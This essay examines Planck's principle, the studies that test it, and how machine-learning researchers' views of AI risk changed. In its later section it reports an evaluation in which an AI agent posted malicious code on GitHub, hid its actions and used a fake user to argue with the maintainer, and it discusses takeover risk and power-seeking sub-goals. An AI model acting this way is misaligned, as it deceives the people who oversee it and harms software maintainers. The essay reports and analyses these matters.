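# Planck's principle and machine-learning researchers' resistance to AI risk arguments

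## Planck's claim and the three ways opinion in a field can change

Planck's principle is the claim that new scientific ideas win mainly because their opponents die and newcomers replace them, not because anyone persuades the opponents. It is named after Max Planck (1858–1947), the German physicist whose work on heat radiation in 1900 began quantum theory. In a short memoir, published in German in 1948 and in English in 1949 in *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers*, Planck wrote that a new scientific truth does not win by persuading its opponents and "making them see the light". It wins because they eventually die and the next generation grows up already knowing it.

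AI risk arguments are arguments that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. In a common version, training leaves a system with aims that its developers did not intend, and a capable enough system then resists correction. Many established researchers in machine learning, the field that builds AI systems, have at some point rejected, ignored or ridiculed these arguments. If Planck's principle holds, trying to persuade them is mostly wasted effort, and the field will accept the arguments as its students replace them.

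However, Planck was writing about ideas he already knew to be true, and anyone in a minority can quote him. The botanist Friedrich-Wilhelm Bentrup did so in *Water ascent in trees and lianas* (2016), at the end of his defence of a disputed theory of how water climbs trees. Before that, 45 supporters of the standard theory had signed a letter against a review that proposed the rival one. The quotation is not evidence for either theory.

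### Planck's own case

Planck complained that his doctoral thesis, which he completed at Munich in 1879, had no effect on the physicists of the day. It dealt with the second law of thermodynamics, the law that heat does not pass by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. Planck put the law more sharply, stating that no means can completely reverse the conduction of heat. Hermann von Helmholtz, one of his teachers in Berlin, probably never read the thesis. Gustav Kirchhoff, who also taught him there, expressly disapproved of it. Rudolf Clausius, whose work Planck was building on, did not answer his letters and was not at home when Planck went to see him in Bonn.

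Planck later had a dispute with the school of "energetics" around the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, which wanted to base physics on energy and do without atoms. Its members likened heat passing from a hot body to a cold one to a weight sinking from a greater height to a smaller one. Planck thought the comparison was fundamentally wrong, because the weight on a pendulum climbs back up, but heat that has spread into a cold body does not come back. He could not get a hearing against the authority of Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach: "All my sound arguments fell on deaf ears."

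Planck's side won, though he concedes that his own arguments had nothing to do with it. The atomic theory of the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann decided the matter by explaining why heat flows only one way. So Planck's famous sentence ends his own account of a dispute that was settled by argument.

Some of the opponents also changed their minds. Ostwald accepted atoms in 1909, more than twenty years before he died, after Jean Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion (the jitter of tiny particles in a liquid) had confirmed the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its account of modern atomism, credits those experiments with removing the remaining opposition among scientists. That is a slight overstatement, since Mach seems to have rejected atoms until he died in 1916. Some scientists may also have been more receptive to Planck's arguments than he remembered. In *Max Planck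 as Scientist* (1913), Albert Einstein wrote that Planck's 1896 polemic against energetics had undoubtedly had a significant influence on people working in the area.

Planck was an opponent too. Boltzmann treated the second law as a law of probability. Molecules have vastly more disorderly arrangements than orderly ones, so disorder (which physicists measure as entropy) nearly always grows but could in principle shrink occasionally. Planck insisted that the law had no exceptions. He admits that he had been indifferent and even somewhat hostile to Boltzmann's atomic theory, and he approved the publication of a paper in which his pupil Ernst Zermelo pointed out a gap in Boltzmann's proof.

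Physics World's *Max Planck*, an article for the centenary of quantum theory, describes how Planck changed his mind about atoms. In 1882, still in his twenties, he predicted that physics would eventually have to abandon them. His opposition weakened during the 1890s as he saw how much the atomic hypothesis could explain. Late in 1900, needing to derive his new radiation formula, he turned to the probabilistic concept of entropy he had ignored for years. He later called this step "an act of desperation". He still believed that the second law of thermodynamics was absolute, a last reservation he dropped only in about 1912, in his fifties.

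Conversion is a change of mind by someone who stays in the field. Planck himself converted twice, so his career fits his principle awkwardly. One conversion took some thirty years, and for about twelve of them he used Boltzmann's method without accepting what it meant. The other concerned quanta. According to Physics World, he realized only in about 1908, largely through the analysis of the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz, that classical physics could not explain his own constant.

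### How the sentence became a slogan

The line that science advances "one funeral at a time" is a later paraphrase of Planck. Garson O'Toole, who writes the website Quote Investigator, reports in *Adage* (2017) that the economist Paul Samuelson used "funeral by funeral" in 1975 and credited Planck with the idea. The phrase also appears in the 1976 edition of Samuelson's textbook *Economics*, in a passage on how Keynes's ideas became conventional wisdom. Samuelson's version is catchier but narrower, because it mentions only the deaths of opponents, while Planck's sentence also includes the upbringing of the young.

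Planck cared at least as much about how the next generation is taught. He had made the same point earlier, in *The Philosophy of Physics* (1936), which *The New Science* reprints. He wrote there that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul", referring to the persecutor of Christians who became an apostle, and he drew a lesson about planning what schools teach.

Much of the sentence's standing among philosophers and historians comes from Thomas Kuhn, who quoted it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He set it beside a similar remark by Darwin, who did not expect to convince experienced naturalists and looked to the young ones. Kuhn argued that scientists who hold different paradigms (the shared theories, methods and standard problems of a field) cannot settle their differences by proof. In his view, scientists who resist a new paradigm all their lives break no rule of science.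 Such scientists trust that the old paradigm will solve its remaining problems, and this trust also makes patient everyday research possible.

Kuhn qualifies this on the next page, writing of scientists that "most of them can be reached in one way or another". He expected scientists to convert a few at a time, leaving only the last holdouts to die unconvinced. He thought quantitative success was especially persuasive. One of his examples is Planck's radiation law of 1900, whose accuracy quickly won over many physicists.

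### Arrivals, departures and conversion

Opinion in a field can change because people with different views enter it, because people with different views leave it (through death, retirement or a change of subject), or because people who stay change their minds. The first two make up turnover, and the third is conversion. All three usually happen at once, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

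Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, give a way to work it out. They adapt the Price equation, which biologists use to split a change in some trait of a population into its sources:

R × (new average − old average) = i × (average of arrivals − old average) − e × (average of departures − old average) + r × (average change among those who stay)

For a yes-or-no opinion, the average is the share of people who accept the idea. R is the size of the field at the end of the period divided by its size at the start. The letters i, e and r are the numbers of people who arrive, leave and stay, each divided by the starting size, so r = 1 − e and R = r + i. The e term has a minus sign because the average rises when people less favourable than average leave. In the last term, people who give up the idea offset people who take it up. The equation follows from counting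 people and assumes no theory, so it holds whatever the reasons for the change.

In an invented example, a field has 1,000 people, 20 percent of whom accept some idea. Over a few years, 50 people leave, 10 percent of whom accept the idea, and 1,000 arrive, 40 percent of whom accept it. Acceptance among the 950 who stay rises by 10 percentage points. The field now has 1,950 people, so R is 1.95, i is 1, e is 0.05 and r is 0.95.

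| Route | Term in the equation (points) | Contribution after dividing by R (points, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 1 × (40 − 20) = 20 | 10.3 |
| Departures | −0.05 × (10 − 20) = 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Conversion | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 4.9 |
| Total | 30 | 15.4 |

Acceptance rises from 20 to 35.4 percent. This matches the head count, in which 195 of the original 200 supporters stay, conversion adds 95 and the arrivals add 400, for a total of 690 supporters among 1,950 people.

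Departures contribute almost nothing, and this does not depend on the 10 percent. Even if all 50 people who left had been opponents, their departure would have added only half a point, so deaths hardly matter in a field that grows this fast. Suppose instead that the field stays the same size, with 50 people leaving and 50 arriving, the same views within each group as before, and no conversion. Acceptance then rises by only 1.5 points, and departures account for a third of that. Planck described something closer to this second field, but machine learning has grown very quickly and is closer to the first.

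The equation shows whose opinions moved the average, but not why. A student who learns an idea in a first course counts as an arrival, and so does a mature physicist who switches fields because they already found the idea convincing. Planck had only the student in mind. The departures term counts only the opinion that leaves with the person, so it misses other effects a death can have.

Sobchuk and Beheim applied the method to fiction, where a book usually has one author and the author's age is on record. They used 23,162 works by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940. A statistical model sorted the books' vocabulary into 200 topics, and the equation then split each topic's rise or fall from one five-year period to the next into three parts. On average, arrivals made up 38.4 percent of the total weight, departures 18.5 percent and individual change 43 percent. Turnover, meaning arrivals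 and departures together, therefore made up 57 percent, although individual change was the largest single part.

Two of the topics changed by different routes. Writing about war surged around 1915–1920, mostly because authors who were already publishing turned to it. Tales of trappers and the wilderness spread at the turn of the century as new writers, Jack London among them, began to publish. The genre declined from the 1920s as those writers retired, and hardly any of them had to be persuaded to abandon it.

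Arrivals had about twice the effect of departures, even though everyone who arrives must eventually leave. This is because most authors start publishing in their twenties but stop at all ages and for many reasons, so a generation arrives together and leaves gradually. When Sobchuk and Beheim simulated authors whose careers were all the same length, the two effects were about equal.

The split between turnover and conversion in fiction is a poor guide to the split in a science, because a topic in a novel is not a belief that an experiment could refute. The two authors also compare fiction with the board game Go. Beheim had earlier used the same method to study the spread of a popular opening move and found that turnover played a minimal part. The players themselves changed, because a bad opening soon loses games. The two authors guess that science falls somewhere between Go and novels. If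 they are right about the reason, the split in a science depends heavily on how soon a mistaken view has bad consequences for the person who holds it. AI risk arguments concern a catastrophe that has not happened, so a researcher can be wrong about them in either direction for years without any experiment failing as a result.

### Strong and weak readings

People who cite Planck's principle mean different things by it. On the strong reading, opponents almost never convert, and a field changes its mind only through turnover. In the equation, this means that the average change among those who stay is close to zero. Ostwald and Planck himself are both counterexamples, and Planck's own claim was weaker. The German original, which the blog post *Science advances one funeral at a time* (2016) reprints, uses the verb *pflegt*, which limits the claim to how a new truth *usually* prevails. The English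 translation drops this qualification. Planck's earlier remark about Saul and Paul is also qualified, with the word "rarely".

A weaker reading of Planck's claim is that older scientists do change their minds, but more slowly than younger ones. If so, much of the change in a field's average opinion comes from people who stay in the field, and their rate of conversion should differ by age. Several studies have looked for that difference and found that age matters little.

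Another weak reading concerns power more than stubbornness. Eminent scientists may deter rival work while they are active, either through their influence over journals, funding and jobs or because nobody wants to challenge them. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues examined this possibility by studying the deaths of leading life scientists. On this reading, one death can change a field even though it removes only one opinion, and most of the effect would appear in the equation's arrivals term.

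## Tests of the claim among scientists

Most tests of Planck's principle check whether older scientists accepted an eventually successful theory later than younger ones did. Another kind of test follows a line of research after one of its leading figures dies. Jones and colleagues, in a review quoted by Sobchuk and Beheim, describe the evidence as "more generally mixed". The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. The age studies give Planck's principle little support, while the study of scientists' deaths gives more support, but to a somewhat different claim.

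### Do older scientists accept new theories later?

In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond studied how British scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution after 1859. A large majority had accepted it by 1869, and their age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they did so. The few who still held out after 1869 were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. The age effect therefore appeared only among the last holdouts, which is roughly where Kuhn expected one.

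Some later accounts omit the holdouts. Fischer (2023), in *Max Planck on innovation and age*, writes that age did not influence the acceptance of evolution among 78 scientists, judging by their written opinions from 1859 to 1869. He cites *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995), by Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker.

Diamond later tested the principle on cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history. In *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980), he classified 117 people as cliometricians or not and compared their years of birth. Younger people were more likely to be cliometricians, and the difference was statistically significant, but year of birth explained less than 10 percent of the variance in acceptance.

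Age can explain little of the variance in a yes-or-no outcome even when younger and older people differ considerably. If 65 percent of the younger half of a profession accept a method and 35 percent of the older half do, age explains only 9 percent of the variance, even though the younger half are nearly twice as likely to accept it. Diamond's result therefore means that age was not the main influence, but it may still have had a sizeable effect. The result also can't distinguish stubbornness from differences in training. A historian born in 1940 could have learned cliometrics as a student, while one born in 1910 would have had to take it up in mid-career.

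Diamond also tested the principle on marginal utility theory, which in the 1870s changed how economists explain prices. He questioned the value of this test because it was hard to say when each economist had accepted the theory, and because the people in his sample were between 4 and 34 years old when it appeared.

Plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of large, slowly moving plates, is the hardest case to reconcile with Planck's principle. Geologists had fiercely attacked Alfred Wegener's related idea of continental drift in the 1920s, and most still rejected large movements of the crust well into the 1960s. Discoveries on the sea floor and in the study of earthquakes then shifted opinion in the field in 1966–67. By the early 1970s the great majority of earth scientists had accepted the theory.

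Peter Messeri (1988), in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories*, used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who were doing relevant research in the 1960s to find the year each began working on the assumption that the crust moves. Those who had switched by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not, and those who switched in 1964 were 23 years further on. The gap narrowed from 1966 and then reversed, with the remaining converts tending to be younger. Few scientists switched early, so the exact averages are imprecise, but the direction of the early gap is the opposite of what Planck would have predicted.

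Messeri's explanation is that supporting an unpopular theory can damage a career, so a senior scientist with a secure job can take a risk that a young one who still needs a post cannot. Once the theory becomes respectable, the risk disappears, and young scientists adopt it faster because they have less invested in the old view. Sobchuk and Beheim also think job security is the likely reason.

The acceptance of Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory, which replaced the older idea that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, followed a similar pattern. Messeri cites a study by McCann of scientific papers from 1760 to 1795. Over the whole period, younger authors were more likely to use the new theory. But the earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men, and younger authors became more likely to adopt the theory only after 1785, when it was already winning. This fits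 the job-security explanation, but the early converts also had close ties to Lavoisier and may simply have heard the arguments first.

The speed of these changes is also evidence against the strong reading of Planck's principle. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, points out in an essay for the website Edge that plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook example in a dozen years. If careers last about 40 years and a field stays the same size, only 30 percent of its members are replaced in that time. Turnover alone could not have taken the theory's support from a small minority of geologists to a large majority, so many must have changed their minds. The inference is weaker in a field that grows quickly.

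Messeri applies the same reasoning to Planck's own story. Little more than ten years seem to have passed between Planck's first failures to get a hearing and the general acceptance of his thesis. Ostwald, one of the opponents Planck complained about, was only five years older than Planck, while Boltzmann, whose work settled the matter, was fourteen years older.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, write that tests have consistently found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept new theories. However, these studies include only theories that were eventually accepted, so they would miss any good theory that older scientists managed to stop altogether.

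### Age and the kind of work scientists do

Larger and more recent studies find differences by age in what scientists write, not in which theories they accept. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were especially likely to try newer ideas.

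A study in *Science* by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans covers 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that the study found older scientists make more new connections between existing ideas but produce less disruptive work. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it was built on. The average age of a scientist's references also rises by about one month for each year of their career, or two and a half years over a thirty-year career.

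Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026) likewise presented the study as a sign that Planck may have been right. But the citation figures do not show that older scientists reject new ideas. A geologist could accept plate tectonics at 60, yet keep citing the papers of their youth and never write anything disruptive again.

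The age of the person proposing an idea also seems to matter. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, also about biomedical research, found that scientists close to an innovator in the network of researchers adopted young innovators' ideas the most, while more distant scientists adopted mid-career innovators' ideas the most. A young scientist's idea may therefore spread slowly among distant scientists even if older scientists are no more stubborn than anyone else.

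### What happens when a star scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues suspected that scientific revolutions were the wrong place to look for Planck's effect, because scientists have a lot to lose by resisting a theory as successful as plate tectonics. In ordinary research, where no single result settles the matter, an eminent scientist has more room to keep a field from changing.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" started from a list of 12,935 star scientists, meaning life scientists in roughly the top 5 percent by funding, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61. About half died after a long illness and 41 percent died suddenly.

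The team then defined each star's subfields without using citations or collaborations, since a death might change both. It took the papers from each star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the position life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical research, found other papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. Each such group counted as a subfield.

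The biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in his final five years, so he had 12 subfields, one for each paper. The subfield built around his 1998 paper on how budding yeast forms spores contained 72 related papers. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total. These averaged about 76 papers each when the star died, so they were far smaller than what most people would call a field.

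Subfields tend to grow, peak and fade whether or not a star dies, so the team needed a comparison group. For each paper by a star who had died, they looked for papers from the same journal and year whose last author was a star who was still alive. The two stars had to be within five years of each other in age, and the two papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. This produced 31,142 control subfields. One of the matches for Herskowitz's yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The team then assigned each control subfield the year in which the star of its matched subfield had died.

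The method is known as difference-in-differences. In simplified form, it estimates:

effect = (papers after ÷ papers before, where the star died) ÷ (papers after ÷ papers before, in the controls) − 1

If output fell from 10 papers a year to 9 where the star died, and from 10 to 8 in the controls, the effect would be 0.9 ÷ 0.8 − 1, or 12.5 percent. The model also adjusts for the calendar year, the age of the subfield and each subfield's usual level of activity. In the raw averages, activity peaked about two years before the death and then declined in both groups, so an "increase" in this study can mean a slower decline than in the controls. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths, which makes the comparison more credible.

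Azoulay and colleagues left out the star's own papers and divided the rest by whether any author had ever published with the star. Papers by collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the controls, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so their decline lowered the total by about 2 percentage points, while the increase among the others added nearly 8. Total output rose by about 5 percent, but with a margin of error that runs from just below zero to about 11 percent. The changes grew over the years after the star's death. Research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) followed much the same pattern.

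The extra papers were unusually good, at least going by citations. This is the change in papers by non-collaborators, sorted by how many citations each paper eventually received compared with other biomedical papers from the same year:

| Citation rank of the paper | Change after the star's death | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −2.8% | No |
| Second quarter | +0.8% | No |
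| Third quarter | +3.1% | No |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13.3% | Yes |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26.1% | Yes |
| Top 1 percent | +37.7% | Yes |

The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on different literature. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14 percent, while the number that did cite it did not rise. The new papers also cited more recent work.

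Most of the growth in papers after a star's death came not from the star's rivals but from outsiders, scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They were not necessarily young, and hardly any of the papers came from people publishing for the first time. This supports only part of what Planck wrote. A death did make room for new ideas, but the people who brought them in were established scientists from outside the subfield, rather than a generation of students who had grown up with those ideas.

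### Why outsiders stayed away

Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence for the obvious explanation, that stars used their power to keep others out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the NIH panels that review grant applications, and another three were journal editors. Excluding these six hardly changed the results.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" infers that eminence itself deterred outsiders, who might reasonably choose to work on something else rather than challenge the leading figure in a subfield. It supports this by comparing more and less eminent stars. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 percent after the death of a star with above-median citations, compared with about 4 percent for other stars. When the stars are split by funding instead, the increases are 18 percent for the better funded and 1 percent for the rest. The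 increase was larger for more eminent stars on all four measures of eminence tested, but judging by the published standard errors, only the funding gap is clearly larger than chance would produce.

They call these breakdowns correlations, not causal effects. A star's death may be close to random, but being highly funded is not, and subfields with highly funded stars may differ in other ways. The inference also relies on ruling out other explanations, but a star can do a lot of harm to a rival through anonymous reviews or a word to a hiring committee, neither of which would have appeared in the data.

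A star's collaborators may be able to keep others out of a subfield after the star dies. In the subfields of the more eminent stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by 14 percent after the death if few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on NIH panels. If more of them had, these papers fell by an estimated 8 percent or about that, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Outsiders also seemed to enter less when a subfield's papers cited its own literature more than was typical or its researchers formed tighter groups of co-authors, but those differences were not statistically significant.

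### What the study leaves open

The study counts papers and grants. It does not record whether the outsiders disagreed with the star, or whether anyone who stayed in the subfield changed their mind, so it could have produced the same results even if the principle were entirely wrong about persuasion.

The new work did not generally overturn the old either. Using a citation-based measure of disruption, Azoulay and colleagues found many small shifts in direction and no radical break. Most of the effect also came from stars who died relatively young. The effect was small and imprecisely estimated for older stars, which fits poorly with Planck's idea that a field changes as its older scientists die. Perhaps older stars had already lost much of their influence, but the study does not establish this.

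It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained. The outsiders did not publish more in total after the deaths, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. A dominant figure may help a young subfield by giving it shared methods and assumptions, and the prospect of becoming one may encourage people to take risks early on. In their 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". In the 2019 article, they call the implications for welfare ambiguous and decline to draw policy conclusions.

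Sobchuk and Beheim incorrectly cite the study as showing that the deaths of key scientists led their subfields to collapse. Only the collaborators' output fell sharply. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) uses the star-death data for a different purpose and includes the deaths as a control. It relies on the earlier finding and does not test it independently.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to other sciences. Where research needs expensive equipment, insiders who control access to it are more likely to take over when a leader dies. Where people work alone or in very small groups, newcomers may face fewer obstacles in the first place. They also leave open whether the pattern holds in industrial research, where the market helps decide which problems people work on. This uncertainty matters a lot for machine learning because companies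 do much of the leading research.

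## How machine-learning researchers' views of AI risk have changed

David Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, in one of the few groups then working on deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on data instead of programming rules by hand. He had entered the field largely because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and as far as he knows, only one person had done so before him. He recalls expecting that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, would be looking forward to AI replacing people, or would not have thought about it. Most had not thought about it. When a lab-mate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger said it would eat the Earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

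In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject into the news, and researchers felt obliged to respond. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, attributed the fears to people reading too much science fiction. An email argument in the research group ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger also remembers Bengio objecting that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Bengio fairly quickly came to accept that the concern was valid and that a few people should work on it, but he thought the field had more pressing problems. Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and Baidu, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

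Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had been warning publicly about the risk since 2013. The deep-learning researchers around Krueger discounted him as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. Russell is only two years older than Bengio, so the division was more between schools of AI than between generations.

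Krueger recalls that mockery had given way to politeness by about 2016. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would call that cool and describe their own projects. This is one participant's account, and he is an advocate who thinks poorly of the counterarguments he heard. It also mainly concerns deep learning, which was then a small part of AI.

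Researchers' published statements from the time were more varied. Alexander (2015), in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, collected the views of prominent researchers because journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, usually Ng and Yann LeCun. His list included Russell, David McAllester, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). McAllester called machines that design better versions of themselves an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

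Alexander's list shows that some senior researchers already took AI risk seriously. It can't show how common their views were, because he chose people for their strong statements. Not all of them were worried. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected machines to surpass people and welcomed it.

Alexander also quotes Russell as saying that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". If Russell was right, some researchers who later appeared to change their minds may have been admitting what they already thought.

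### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. Krueger recalls all three playing down AI risk in the mid-2010s. Hinton and Bengio have since changed their minds. The three make a useful comparison because they had similar standing and saw much the same evidence.

Hinton had cited Planck years earlier on a different subject. In September 2017 he told Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the method he had helped make famous, which trains a network by tracing its errors back through the layers. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) quotes him citing the funeral line and adding that the future depended on "some graduate student who is deeply suspicious of everything I have said". He was casting himself as the old scientist holding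 back the field, though he was also questioning his own method. The field kept using back-propagation, which still trains today's large language models.

Hinton changed his mind about AI risk in 2023, when he was 75. He left Google that spring and told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he also argues that copies of a digital AI system can share what they learn instantly, which people can't do, and that such systems will develop sub-goals of gaining power and preserving themselves. In the same interview, he admits he was wrong in 2016 when he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. He now thinks he underestimated the time by a factor of about three.

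Bengio changed his mind more slowly. He had gone from dismissing the risk to being mildly concerned by about 2016, and he became a prominent campaigner in 2023, aged 59. He too has said that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made him realize that human-level AI might be much closer than he had assumed.

LeCun did not change his mind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives LeCun's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as effectively zero. LeCun has argued, including in a 2019 article for *Scientific American* with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, that the drive to dominate is a product of evolution and does not come with intelligence, so a machine that never had to compete for survival would not have it unless someone built it in. Hinton's sub-goal argument is a direct reply to this, because a system with almost any aim has a reason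 to avoid being switched off, whether or not it evolved.

LeCun also thinks large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they predict text without understanding the physical world. The progress that alarmed Hinton and Bengio therefore gave him much less reason to worry. Around the end of 2025 he left Meta to found a company that pursues a different approach, so he evidently still held this technical view going into 2026.

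Age does not explain which researchers changed their views. LeCun was 62 in the spring of 2023, younger than Hinton and older than Bengio. Hinton could speak freely because he was near the end of his career and had little to lose, much like the senior geologists who accepted early that continents move, but this does not explain why he became worried.

### The 2023 statement and the 2026 lectures

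In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) puts the number of signatories at more than 350, including public figures as well as AI experts. Krueger says he initiated the statement. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, and LeCun did not.

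The statement made it much harder to claim that no serious researcher was worried, but it is weak evidence of how opinion had changed. Among the signatories, Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds, while Russell had held his view for at least a decade. A signature also doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is.

The two speakers at the 2026 Hinton Lectures, scheduled for 9–11 November in Toronto (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026), also reached their views in different ways. Shivaune Field reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that Hinton told the audience he and his peers had spent their careers assuming that neural networks smarter than people would be a good thing. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it.

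Paul Christiano, who gave the lectures, helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He was already working on how to control advanced AI early in his career, so he counts as an arrival. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate of about 10% for the next year alone.

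Christiano could also cite evidence that nobody had in 2014. Shivaune Field reports one of his examples, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub while attempting a challenge in a safety evaluation. When the software's maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid its actions and created a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable. People who argued earlier that AI was risky could only predict this kind of behaviour, though a sceptic can reply that what happened in one evaluation falls far short of a takeover.

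### What the surveys found

A few famous people can change their minds without the field doing so. The best evidence on the field comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has repeatedly surveyed authors at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

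*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Krueger co-wrote, gives the main results of the 2016 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey and compares it with the earlier ones.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want society to give AI safety research more priority |
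|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change in seven years. The mean fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, and the share of respondents who put the chance at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. The typical researcher therefore did not become more pessimistic in 2023, the year Hinton and Bengio publicly warned about AI risk.

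Answers to two questions directly about extinction hardly changed either. When asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave a median of 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023. When the question limited the cause to people's inability to control AI systems, the median was 10 percent in both years. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the inconsistency suggests that these numbers are rough impressions.

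Support for safety research rose by 21 percentage points between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and by only one point in the following year. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called the problem of making AI do what people actually want very important or among the most important in the field. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. This resembles the polite interest Krueger remembers from conferences.

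After ChatGPT's release, researchers expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. In 2022 their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of it by 2060, only a year earlier than the 2016 forecast. By October 2023 that date had moved to 2047. Fourteen months is too short for newcomers to explain much of a shift that large. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest. Many researchers must therefore have changed their minds about how soon such AI will arrive.

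They did not become more worried as a result. One possible reason is that ChatGPT was clear evidence of what AI could do but weaker evidence of whether people could control something much more capable. For Hinton and Bengio, a nearer date made the danger more pressing, but most of their colleagues seem to have treated the date and the danger as separate questions.

### Newcomers or converts?

Support for safety research could have risen because researchers changed their minds or because new researchers joined the field. AI Impacts' mailing lists give a rough idea of how fast the field grew. For its 2016 survey, the group contacted 1,634 authors who had published the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. For its 2022 survey, it contacted about 4,270, only half of those who had published there in 2021. The number of authors had therefore grown roughly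 fivefold in six years.

Even if everyone from 2015 was still publishing at those conferences, about 80 percent of the 2021 authors were newcomers. If nobody who stayed had changed their mind and those who left had held typical views, support would still be 48 percent among the veterans, and it would have to be 74 percent among the newcomers for the total to reach 69 percent. That is quite possible, so newcomers alone could explain the whole rise.

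However, some of those newcomers were established researchers who had published elsewhere. If only half of the 2021 authors were new to the field, 90 percent of that half would have to favour more safety research for newcomers alone to explain the change. That is much harder to believe, so it is more likely that some researchers changed their minds.

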